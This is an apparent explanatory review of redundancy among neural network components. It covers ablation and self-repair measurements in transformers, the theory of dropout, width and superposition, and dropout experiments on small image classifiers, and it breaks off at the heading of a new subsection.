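# Redundancy among neural network components: the roles of dropout, overparameterization and scale

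## What redundancy among components is and how removal tests measure it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a very large number of small calculations. The units that do these calculations are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the results of the layers before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the changeable numbers inside it, in small steps until its outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. Nobody assigns jobs to the units, so researchers have to find out what each part does after training. The obvious method is to remove a part and measure how much worse the network performs. Very often, it performs almost as well as before.

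If removing a part of a network doesn't harm the output, the part may have been idle, contributing nothing. It may instead have been redundant, meaning that it contributed to the output but other parts do the same work or can take it over. Engineers care about redundancy because they want to delete parts permanently (pruning) to make networks cheaper to run. Researchers care because a removal test understates what a redundant part does.

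### Components and the sum behind a logit

A component is any part of a network that one can remove or alter on its own: a single unit (a neuron), a feature map (the grid of values that one filter in an image network produces), an attention head, or a whole layer.

Attention heads are components of the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At every position in the text it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads those numbers and adds to them. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then blocks of ordinary neurons, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, work on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. At the end, the network multiplies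 the final list by a fixed matrix to give each possible next token a score, called its logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

Because components only add to the list, the final list is the sum of their outputs. The logit is therefore also a sum, with one term per component plus a constant, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) set out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If one head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Paris", another adds 0.5, an MLP subtracts 0.3, and nothing else contributes, the logit is 2.2. However, before the final multiplication the network divides the list by a measure of its overall size (normalisation), so the sum is exact only while that divisor keeps its original value.

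### Ablation, direct effect and total effect

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. These methods don't all remove the same thing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference set, so anything constant across it, such as generic grammar processing, stays in place.

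In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) borrowed formal definitions of two measurements from the study of causation. The direct effect is what a component itself adds to the output score while every other component keeps its original value. In a transformer, this is the component's own term in the sum. The total effect is the change in the output after ablating the component and letting the rest of the network respond.

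If nothing downstream responded, ablating a component would change the logit by exactly the loss of its own term. Rushing and Nanda measure the discrepancy:

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the component's direct effect)

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, ablating the head changes that effect by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so changes elsewhere in the network have made up for about three fifths of the lost effect.

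### Four conditions behind a harmless removal

Suppose that ten components each add 1 to a score, and that the network gives the right answer whenever the score is at least 6. Removing any one component lowers the score to 9, and removing any four lowers it to 6, so the answer is still right in both cases. Removing any five makes it wrong. No single component is necessary or sufficient for the right answer. This kind of causation is diffuse, and the output is overdetermined because more components contribute to it than are needed.

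If we add an eleventh component that contributes 0, removing any single component still changes no answer, and removing any five of the original ten still makes the network fail. Someone who counted harmless removals would now report eleven redundant components instead of ten, although the network is no better protected.

Two further arrangements, duplicates and backups, look the same when only one component is removed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates them with a stock example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, they are duplicates. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it had she missed, Billy's rock is a backup, a component that contributes little until another one fails.

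In terms of the voting example, duplicates are two components that each send the full signal of 6 to a later unit that passes on at most 6. The cap is needed because contributions to a logit add up. If the second copy wrote directly to the logit, it would raise it, and removing that copy would lower it again. In a backup arrangement, a primary component adds 6, while a second adds 0 when the primary is present and 6 once it is removed.

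| Condition | Contribution in the intact network | Score after one removal | Score after joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle component | 0 | unchanged | no lower than without its removal |
| Two duplicates | 6 each, read at the input of the capped unit | unchanged | falls by 6 |
| Ten weak votes | 1 each | falls by 1 | falls by 1 per vote; the answer fails at the fifth |
| Primary and backup | 6 for the primary, 0 for the backup | unchanged, whichever one goes | falls by 6 |

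After one removal, the answer alone shows no difference between these rows, but the score distinguishes the votes from the other rows. Duplicates clearly contribute, yet removing one changes nothing. The direct effect on the logit is the wrong measure of their contribution here, because it is zero for both duplicates, which affect the output only through the capped unit.

A backup component is hard to identify because, measured on its own, it looks exactly like an idle one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this difficulty can be one of principle by constructing a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network. No score built from those quantities can separate the two. They can be separated only by removing the primary component first.

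A useful measure is the interaction between two components, which is the damage from removing both minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For two votes it is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. For duplicates, or for a primary and its backup, it is 6 − 0 − 0 = 6. Those two pairs differ in how the remaining component's output responds to the removal, since a duplicate's output stays the same when the other copy is removed, while a backup's output rises when the primary is removed.

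Gong and colleagues give a real example from GPT-2 small, in which the model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. Three heads are mainly responsible for writing that name to the output, yet ablating all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each of the eleven alone.

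Joint tests take a lot of compute, though. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs, and as the sets get larger, there are soon too many to test. If a primary component is already known, one can remove it and re-test the others one by one, as Gong and colleagues do. Among duplicates, there is no primary component to start from, as Mueller notes.

It helps to run the test in reverse, starting with a network whose components carry the wrong signal and restoring them one at a time. Restoring one duplicate brings back the whole answer, while restoring one of ten components that contribute equally to a score brings back a tenth of it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this in terms of logic gates. Removal tests find every member of a sum but can miss members of an OR gate, where any single input is enough. Restoration tests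 find both but can miss members of an AND gate, where every input is necessary.

Mueller cautioned that causes in neural networks usually add up, so that each has a small, measurable effect on the score, and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous duplicates in a large language model. Some later evidence fits the voting picture well. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models answer questions about images when the image contradicts what the model learned in training. It found 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B that push towards the learned answer. Of the answers that flipped when the experimenters removed all 21, 85.5% did not flip when they removed any single head. Single removals still lowered the learned answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, as expected if each head contributes a vote. In a smaller model, PaliGemma 3B, the share of answers that flipped only under group removal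 was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so how widely the effect is spread across heads varies a good deal between models.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It covers 50 sets of two or more heads. Removing all the heads in a set produced a chosen language deficit, but removing any one of them alone did not. On a short-answer test, restoring all the heads recovered at least half of the lost items in 39 of 41 cases, while restoring the best single head did so in only 10. If the heads had been duplicates, restoring one should usually have been enough.

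### Repair without a backup

A positive self-repair figure does not show that a backup exists. Rushing and Nanda describe a simpler possibility, in which one component adds x to a logit and a later one, in response, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The formula then gives 0.7x of repair, although no other component has taken over the first one's role.

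Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, therefore split the repair into parts that add up exactly:

output harm = removed contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalisation change

Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which the backup response contributed 0.51 and released suppression 0.32. The 0.51 is a net figure across all the remaining heads and MLPs, some of which changed in the opposite direction.

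Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and doubt that components respond to damage itself. They took pairs of otherwise similar true and false statements and gradually moved a key component's value from its normal setting (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value on the opposite statement (λ = −1). For 68 of 81 downstream units in four models, the contribution followed a straight line, own + γλ, whereas a unit that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then jump. The slope γ was negative in 52 of the 68, meaning that the unit contributed more to the right answer as the key component's signal weakened. They call such units counterweights and conclude that these units already oppose the key component before ablation, which releases that opposition.

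The straight lines are good evidence against a switch, at least on one true-or-false task and in a smaller check in GPT-2 small. They are weaker evidence against backups, because a unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 adds nothing in the intact network and adds 1 once the signal is gone. Such a unit is a counterweight by their definition, and it is also what others mean by a backup. "Responds only to damage" is therefore best read as describing when a component contributes, not as claiming that it contains a damage detector.

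### How ablation misleads

Ablation puts a network into internal states that did not occur in training, so some of the measured effect comes from the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the component. Zero is not a neutral value for most components. Replacing a component's value with its average can be just as unnatural. Mueller mentions two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, a combination that never occurs.

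Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried, and spoofing is the damage done when the replacement value gives later components misleading information. They reduce spoofing by searching for the constant replacement that does the least damage. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because its expected damage is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name task, this minimum was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from the mean. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods was therefore spoofing. Spoofing inflates a component's apparent importance, whereas self-repair hides its importance,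 and both can affect a single ablation figure.

No form of ablation is consistently less damaging than the others. In image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero ablation significantly less damaging than mean ablation. This may be because zero is a more typical value for a feature map than for an attention head's output.

Normalisation also distorts removal tests. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda checked one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where the head mattered most. The divisor fell in 90.66% of cases under resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

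Coding errors can also make a removal test invalid. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small. Each attention layer in this model places its twelve heads' outputs side by side, multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them, and adds the result to the residual stream. The program zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removed a little of every head's output and left most of the intended head's output channels untouched. On a task that required copying a repeated word sequence, the program's importance scores had a correlation of 0.057 with those from the correct method, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

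Huang also warns that accuracy can hide the effect of removing a component. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying items right and 0.0% of a set of addition problems. Accuracy at zero cannot fall, and accuracy near 100% can stay the same while the model's confidence drops. The log-probability of the right answer can reveal a change in both cases, and it would also reveal the loss of one of ten components that support the same answer. Even with the correct code and this finer measure, Huang could not show that the top five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, because the difference was borderline in the main run and weaker in a larger one.

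### The question about training

These tests don't show why a network has idle parts, duplicates, votes or backups. To explain them, it is natural to look at training. Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step, makes every unit unreliable and so might favour duplicates or backups. Overparameterization, meaning more parameters than the network needs to fit its training data, might leave components idle or spread one job across many weak votes. Larger models have room for all these kinds of redundancy, but they also have more distinct things to learn. We want to know which of these training choices produces which kind of redundancy, and how much.

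## What theory predicts about dropout, surplus width and limited capacity

Of the three training choices, dropout has the most direct link to redundancy, because it ablates units during training. Each training step adjusts the parameters so that the remaining units do better without the missing ones. After training, every unit stays on. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) proposed omitting half of the units on each training example to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidental patterns in its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

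Dropout is meant to keep units from becoming too dependent on each other. Without it, a unit may help only when several particular other units are present, for example because it corrects their mistakes. Dropout often removes those partners during training, which strengthens units that help in many different combinations. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, compared this to conspiracies, where ten groups of five people are probably a better way to cause havoc than one group that needs fifty people to play their parts. If each person turns up with probability 0.9, all fifty turn up only 0.5% of the time, whereas at least one of the ten small groups is complete 99.99% of the time.

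Ten groups that can each do the job are redundant, so by this analogy dropout should produce redundancy. But Srivastava and colleagues still expected the units in a layer to learn to do different things. They called copying each unit a poor solution, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line. Suppose a layer has to pass on four numbers and any one unit may fail. Storing each number twice takes eight units. Five units are enough if the fifth carries the sum of the other four, because a later layer can work out a missing number by subtraction. However, the later layer would have to detect which unit had failed, and a dropped unit outputs zero, which can also be a normal value.

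### A penalty on large contributions

For a simple network, we can calculate exactly what dropout adds to the training objective. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the units in one layer, so that unit i, with activation x_i and weight w_i, contributes w_i x_i. Dropout at rate p sets each activation to 0 with probability p and multiplies the surviving activations by 1/(1−p) to keep the average output the same. At p = 0.5, this doubles them. Each contribution therefore has a random multiplier with mean 1 and variance p/(1−p).

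Units drop out independently of each other, so the variances of their contributions add up. The expected squared error of a noisy output is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. If y is the correct output, then

expected loss = (y − Σ w_i x_i)² + p/(1−p) · Σ (w_i x_i)²

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is a penalty that grows with the square of each unit's contribution. Srivastava and colleagues derive the same penalty for linear regression, using p for the probability of keeping a unit instead of dropping it.

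Suppose the correct output is 1 and p = 0.5, so p/(1−p) = 1. If one unit produces the whole output, the network outputs either 0 or 2, and the squared error is 1 every time. If ten units contribute 0.1 each, the penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. In general, splitting the output equally among n units divides the penalty by n.

The penalty also pushes the average output below the target. At p = 0.5, expected loss is lowest when the average output is 0.5 with one unit, or 0.91 with ten equal units. Spreading the work across more units can therefore bring the average output closer to the target as well as reduce noise.

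The dropout penalty is especially large when contributions cancel. If one unit contributes 3 and another contributes −2, the total is still 1, but the penalty at p = 0.5 is 9 + 4 = 13. This expresses mathematically the claim that dropout discourages units from correcting each other's mistakes.

The formula is the same whether the ten units compute the same thing or ten different things. Either way, the units are votes, because their outputs add up and removing one lowers the score by 0.1. The formula leaves out backups because it treats each contribution as fixed, whereas a backup's output depends on whether another component is present. A backup in a later layer could reduce the noise from dropout by filling in when an earlier unit is missing. Dropout could plausibly produce backups for this reason, but this doesn't follow from the penalty.

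Classifiers and language models usually train on the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right answer. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) shows that for a family of simple models that includes logistic regression, which uses this loss, dropout is equivalent, to a first-order approximation, to a penalty on squared weights, rescaled for each input feature. Compared with an ordinary weight penalty, it favours features that are rare but useful. Dropping a feature that is absent from an example changes nothing, so the feature's weight is penalized only when the feature occurs.

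For a single example, we can calculate the loss without the approximation. A two-class classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 99% has a lead of about 4.6 logits and a cross-entropy loss of 0.01. If one unit supplies the whole lead, dropout with p = 0.5 reduces the lead to zero half the time, and the average loss rises to 0.35. If ten units supply equal parts, the average loss is 0.026. Dropout therefore favors spreading the lead across units under cross-entropy as well as squared error.

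Srivastava and colleagues note that the assumptions behind one method of averaging out dropout's noise become weaker as layers are added. For a network with many layers, the penalty therefore suggests the direction of dropout's effect but does not describe the effect precisely.

### Equal contributions can still be indispensable

In this calculation the units' activations were given, but a real network can also change what its units compute. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analysed this case for a linear network, whose units only add and scale, with one hidden layer between input and output. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, that the correct output is a linear function of the input, and that training minimises squared error.

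Call a hidden unit's strength s_i the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. Averaged over inputs, the dropout penalty becomes

p/(1−p) · Σ s_i²

When numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal. Mianjy and colleagues prove that in any linear network with the lowest possible dropout loss, all hidden units have equal strength, so none is idle unless the network always outputs zero. The proof works because any linear network's weights can be changed to make its hidden units equally strong without changing the function it computes, so evening out the units never reduces accuracy.

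When both layers share the same weights, every local minimum is equalized too, however low the dropout rate. In simulations with 20 and 80 hidden units, the differences in strength disappeared during training, and did so faster at higher dropout rates.

But units can have equal strength without being redundant. Suppose a network with two hidden units passes on two independent signals, with strengths 3 and 1. If each unit carries one signal, the sum of their squared strengths is 9 + 1 = 10. If both units carry a mixture of the two signals, each can have strength 2, and the sum falls to 8. Losing either unit now damages both signals. Causation is spread more evenly across the units, but neither is redundant, because two independent signals require two units.

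With four hidden units, the lowest possible sum for the same function is 4, with a strength of 1 for each unit. One way to reach it is to have three units carry the strong signal and one carry the weak signal. Although all four units have equal strength, removing one of the first three leaves two others that carry the strong signal, while removing the fourth deletes the weak signal completely.

Training can also change which signals the network passes on. Mianjy and colleagues show that dropout shrinks every signal by the same amount and eliminates those that are too weak. If the correct strengths are 3 and 1 and p = 0.5, a network with two hidden units does best by passing on the strong signal at strength 2 and dropping the weak one. Both units then carry the same signal. A network with four hidden units keeps both signals, at strengths of 2.33 and 0.33. In this model, dropout creates redundancy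 in the narrow network, but the network loses the weaker signal.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to ordinary networks. Most of them pass each unit's sum through a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Equalizing mixes signals within a unit, and with a nonlinear function this generally changes what the network computes. The result also concerns average strength, and two units with the same average strength can contribute very different amounts on a given input.

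### The copying argument

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* argues that dropout gives only limited protection against the removal of units. A network that has memorised its training examples and has spare capacity could protect a piece of information from dropout by copying it to several other units. Training would reward it only for making enough copies to survive the dropout rate. The network would then cope with losing as many units as it did in training, but would still depend heavily on its units if it lost more.

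If any one of k copies is sufficient, dropout at rate p removes all of them at once with probability p^k. At p = 0.1 and k = 3, this is 0.001, so a fourth copy could prevent a failure in at most one training step in a thousand. At p = 0.5, the same protection takes ten copies.

This seems to conflict with the dropout penalty, which keeps falling as the output is divided among more units. The difference comes from how later units combine the signals. In the copying argument, one surviving copy is as good as three, so the signals must pass through something that caps their total, like the capped unit that duplicates need. The expected damage then falls exponentially with the number of copies. In the penalty calculation, the contributions add up, so each missing unit makes the output slightly wrong, and the expected damage falls only as 1/n, where n is the number of units. At p = 0.1, if a missing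 output counts as damage of 1, three sufficient copies reduce the expected damage to 0.001. With equal contributions that add up, the same reduction takes about 110 units.

So dropout should produce a few copies of each signal where later units cap their input, and spread it across many more units where they add their input up. Each added unit helps less than the one before. At p = 0.5, going from one unit to two reduces the penalty by 0.5, while going from ten to eleven reduces it by 0.009. Even a small drawback to using another unit would eventually stop the spread.

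The arrangements also behave differently when someone removes more units than dropout did. The table assumes random removal without rescaling the remaining units.

| Share of units removed | Signals lost, three copies each (enough for p = 0.1) | Signals lost, ten copies each (enough for p = 0.5) | Score remaining, many equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 90% |
| 30% | 2.7% | under 0.001% | 70% |
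| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 20% |

If the network contains copies, its breaking point depends on the dropout rate used in training. Failure can be fairly sudden when an answer depends on several signals. With three copies of each of ten necessary signals, at least one copy of every signal survives 99% of the time when 10% of components are removed, 76% at 30%, and 26% at 50%. If the network relies on votes instead, the breaking point depends on the margin, which is how far the score exceeds what the answer requires. Dropout might increase that margin, but the arithmetic doesn't tie the breaking point to the dropout rate. Cumulative ablation curves for networks trained at different dropout rates can therefore help distinguish copies from votes.

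### What width does without dropout

A wide network may withstand random removals even if its training involved no dropout at all. Suppose that the output is an average over N units:

output = (1/N) · Σ a_i σ(x, w_i)

Here σ(x, w_i) is the activation of unit i on input x, and a_i is its weight in the output. If we keep M units at random and average over those instead, the error in the network's output is roughly s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the individual terms. The error depends mainly on the number of units kept, just as a random sample of 1,000 people gives about the same precision for a large country as for a city. If s = 1, keeping 100 units gives an error of at most about 0.1, and keeping 10,000 gives at most about 0.01.

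This works only if s stays moderate as the network gets wider. A network could also produce an output of 1 with one unit whose term is N and N−1 units that contribute nothing. The standard deviation is then about √N, and removing a random half of the units destroys the output half of the time. We need a reason to think training doesn't produce such a network.

Shevchenko and Mondelli (2020), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, supply one for a particular kind of training. They call a network dropout stable if its loss changes little when we remove a set of units and rescale the rest. For a network with one hidden layer, they prove that with high probability

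change in loss ≤ C · [√(log M / M) + √(α(D + log N))]

where α is the step size of training and D is the number of weights in each unit's w_i. With small enough steps, the second term is negligible. What remains depends on the number of units kept and not on the number removed.

The theorem does not require dropout during training. "Dropout" in its name refers only to removing units afterwards. The network is stable under this removal because each unit starts as an independent random draw and affects the others only slightly, through the average output. In a very wide network that average is barely random, so the units evolve almost independently, all by the same rule. After training they still resemble independent draws from one distribution, so any large group of units chosen at random is representative of the whole network.

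The conditions are fairly restrictive:

- Training uses stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of small steps based on a few examples at a time, but it sees each example only once. Ordinary image classifiers see the same examples many times.
- The loss is squared error, and the correct outputs and initial output weights are bounded.
- The activation function is smooth and bounded. An extension covers unbounded functions if the inputs, the initial weights and the errors during training are all bounded.
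- The output is divided by N, and the step size is multiplied by N to compensate, so that the units move a substantial distance from their starting values. The theorem doesn't cover the "lazy" kind of training, in which the parameters of a very wide network hardly move.
- The choice of which units to remove doesn't depend on the training run.

The last condition matters a great deal for pruning and removal studies. Suppose half of the units have a term of 3 and the other half a term of −1, so the average is 1. In a wide network, a random half of the units will still average about 1. But if someone removes every unit with a term of 3, the average of the rest is −1. Stability under random removal is therefore weak evidence of stability when someone removes the most important units.

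Without rescaling, removing half of the units halves the output, which is a large error if the target is a number. A classifier would often still choose the same class, because halving all the scores doesn't change which one is highest, but its confidence would fall. Most ablation studies don't rescale, so they are a harsher test than the one in the theorem.

The constant C is another weakness. It grows exponentially with the cube of training time, measured as the number of steps times the step size, so the theorem describes how the error falls with M but doesn't give a useful number for a real network. Shevchenko and Mondelli call improving this an open problem. They also prove a version for networks with at least four layers, in which the first and last layers keep their random starting values. This version requires the number of units kept in each layer to be much larger than the input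 dimension. Tests on trained image classifiers are needed to show whether the prediction holds outside these conditions.

Width and dropout reduce the same kind of noise. If N units contribute 1/N each, the dropout penalty at p = 0.5 is 1/N, or 0.1 for ten units and 0.0001 for ten thousand. Dropout can therefore improve very little in a wide network whose units already contribute this evenly. It should affect redundancy most in narrow networks, and in networks where a few units would otherwise learn to contribute most of the output.

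### When a duplicate costs a feature

We have assumed so far that extra units have no other use. That may be wrong for large networks trained on rich data, where there is always more to learn. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as containing a face or being written in French. If there are more useful features than the network has room for, a second copy of one feature takes up space that another feature could have used.

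*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this shortage in a very small network that has to compress, for example, five features into two units and then reconstruct all five. Errors on more important features count for more. When all the features are active most of the time, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and leaves out the other three. Using the second dimension for another copy of the top feature would improve nothing and would leave out the second feature.

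When each feature is active only rarely, the network represents all five with its two units, which is called superposition. It arranges the features in the plane of the two units like the corners of a pentagon. The features interfere because their directions overlap. If one feature is active with value 1, its two neighbours appear to have a value of 0.31 and the two opposite features a value of −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative values, and it also removes the 0.31 if the network subtracts a constant beforehand. Interference remains when two or more features are active together. That happens on only 0.1% of inputs if each feature is active 1% of the time, but on 81% if each is active half of the time.

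Without dropout, then, a network with limited capacity gains nothing by duplicating features. Dropout changes this, as a simplified case shows. A network has two units, each dropped independently with probability p, and two possible features, one with importance 1 and the other with importance ω. A feature is lost only if no copy survives, and the loss equals its importance. If the units carry different features, the expected loss is p + pω. If both carry the important feature, it is p² + ω. Duplicating the important feature is better only when ω is smaller than p.

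By the same reasoning, a kth copy of the most important feature is worth making only if every feature left out is less than p^(k−1) times as important. At p = 0.1, a second copy is worth making if the best missing feature is less than a tenth as important, and a third if it is less than a hundredth as important. With p = 0, no copy is worth making while any useful feature is missing. The copying argument assumed spare capacity, and under this rule copying soon stops when there is none. Superposition makes the choice less strict, since a copy may only increase the interference between features instead of pushing one out.

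Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this trade in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They first estimated how many features a layer represents, using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's activations down into a longer list of features, most of which are zero on any one input. They then counted the features, giving less weight to those that make up little of the total activation. Four equally active features count as 4, while one feature with 97% of the activation and three with 1% each count as about 1.2 in total.

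Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on three small tasks, each of which was to decide whether the number of ones among four binary digits was odd or even. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to 50%, and the fall was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones. They suggest that dropout forces each feature to occupy several units, which leaves room for fewer features.

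The pattern fits the two-unit example of Mianjy and colleagues, in which dropout eliminated the weaker signal. But it is weak evidence for copies. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have learned less, and the measure counts distinct features, not how many units carry each one. Bereska and colleagues describe the result as preliminary.

Another of their experiments shows the difference between surplus and shortage more directly. They took a small transformer built to reverse a sequence of symbols and compressed its 45-dimensional internal representation into fewer and fewer dimensions. The network used only about 12 effective features, so it could do without most of the 45 dimensions. Once there were fewer dimensions than features, performance got worse and then collapsed. The network did not use superposition, probably because nearly all of its features were active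 on every input.

A layer can have limited capacity without every unit being individually important. In the pentagon, each feature is a direction in the plane of both units, and most of the features use both. Removing one unit does severe damage because it can leave two pairs of features impossible to tell apart. In a layer with 1,000 units, a feature spread evenly over all of them would lose only 0.1% of its signal when one was removed, so the removal would look harmless even if the layer had no spare capacity. Limited capacity is therefore a reason to doubt that units duplicate each other, but not a reason to doubt that effects are spread across many units.

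The arguments from width and capacity differ mainly in what they assume about the task. In Shevchenko and Mondelli's theorem, the task stays fixed while the network grows, so additional units can only sample the same solution more finely. In the superposition model, useful features outnumber the available dimensions, so additional units let the network represent features it previously left out. A wider network trained on the same small set of images is closer to the first case. A larger language model trained on more text may be closer to the second, in which case its extra units need not make it more redundant.

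## Experiments that vary dropout during training

If the arguments above are right, dropout should spread an output over more units or give each signal a few copies. Researchers can check this by training the same network at several dropout rates, then comparing or removing its parts. Most of these experiments use small image classifiers, which take so little compute that researchers can train them many times.

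### Removing units from small networks

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, researchers at DeepMind tested the copying argument on networks with two hidden layers. They trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels, while others learned random labels, which a network can only memorise. The researchers then set more and more units to zero, using ten random orders for each of four networks per condition, and recorded accuracy on the training images.

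Networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels both lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training. The random-label networks began to lose accuracy soon after that point and failed much sooner than the true-label networks, which were about equally robust at all three dropout rates.

The copying argument predicts the random-label result, but a network that relies on votes with a narrow margin could behave the same way. Training at a dropout rate of 0.3 rewards a margin that survives the loss of 30% of the units, and memorising random labels may leave little capacity for a wider margin. Higher dropout rates also made random labels harder to learn, so those networks ended training with worse solutions.

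The result for networks trained on true labels is evidence against minimal copying. If these networks had made only the copies they needed, those trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 should have failed well before those trained with a rate of 0.3. Much of their robustness probably came from something other than the dropout rate. The experiment can't show how much, because it tested only three fairly low rates and included no network trained without dropout.

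*On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) does include a network trained without dropout. It measures how far the output of MNIST networks moves when some of their neurons fail. This error was smaller in the networks trained with dropout than in the one trained without it. The less dropout a network had in training, the closer its error came to the worst case allowed by a mathematical bound. So dropout seems to protect small networks against losing neurons. This is compatible with the similar accuracy curves at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because the output can move a lot before a classifier changes its answer.

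It also matters which units are dropped during training. Standard dropout chooses them at random, whereas the method in *Excitation Dropout* (2018) preferentially drops the units that contribute most to the right answer. This should train the other units to produce the answer without the usual ones, much as a backup component does. The experimenters fine-tuned VGG16, an image network, using excitation dropout, standard dropout or no dropout in one layer of 4,096 units. They then switched off randomly chosen units in that layer, 128 more at a time. The probability of the correct class fell much less steeply in the network trained with excitation dropout than in the other two.

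Removing units at random doesn't show whether the units that took over were backups or were already contributing to the answer. In one example, an image of horse riding, the experimenters instead switched off the most relevant units. The network trained with excitation dropout still based its answer on more of the relevant parts of the image than the other versions did. This is a more direct sign of alternative routes to the answer, but it comes from one image and one randomly selected model per method.

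### Units that become near-copies

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared units directly, which helps show whether they are copies. They trained 270 MNIST networks with 64 units in each hidden layer, nine for each of 30 settings. Fourteen of the settings were dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.70, and the rest varied two kinds of penalty on the size of the weights. After discarding 21 networks with accuracy below 80%, they measured how similar each pair of units in a layer was and sorted the units into groups.

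Dropout sharpened the groups of units more than either weight penalty did, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would blur them by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed and rarely exceeded six. The researchers therefore concluded that the units within each group had become near-copies, perhaps so that one could supply the same information when another dropped out.

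Lange and colleagues found the clearest effect when they measured similarity by how units respond to inputs, for example by the correlation between their activations. When they measured it by how units affect the output, they got quite different groups. Units with near-identical activations can be either duplicates or votes, depending on how later units combine them. The experiment didn't involve removing any units, so it doesn't show which these were.

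The weights of a network show a similar pattern. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph in which neurons are points and weights are the strengths of the links between them. It measures how easily the graph splits into groups that are strongly linked inside and weakly linked to each other. The experimenters used a dropout rate of 0.5 for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used 0.2 because the network failed to learn at 0.5. The networks trained with dropout split more cleanly than those trained without it on all three datasets, with almost no overlap between the two sets of scores. These experimenters too had expected dropout to weaken the grouping, since it encourages each neuron to draw on many earlier ones.

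Lange and colleagues note that near-copies of units would help explain this. Units that do the same work tend to get input from the same earlier units and send output to the same later ones, so they also form a group in the weights.

If dropout makes units more alike, it should also make a network easier to compress. *RED* (2021), which presents a method for merging neurons that do the same thing, found that this depends on how strict the merging is. It retrained ResNet-56, an image network with many layers, on CIFAR-10 with different dropout rates on the last layer, and averaged the results of ten runs. With the strictest merging rule, dropout allowed the method to remove considerably more parameters, although the amount varied widely between runs. The advantage shrank when the rule allowed looser matches and vanished after a further compression step.

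This suggests that dropout made some roughly similar components closely similar, while the total amount of the network that could be compressed stayed about the same. However, dropout acted only on the last layer here, and a network with dropout throughout might behave differently.

### Copying information that several units hold jointly

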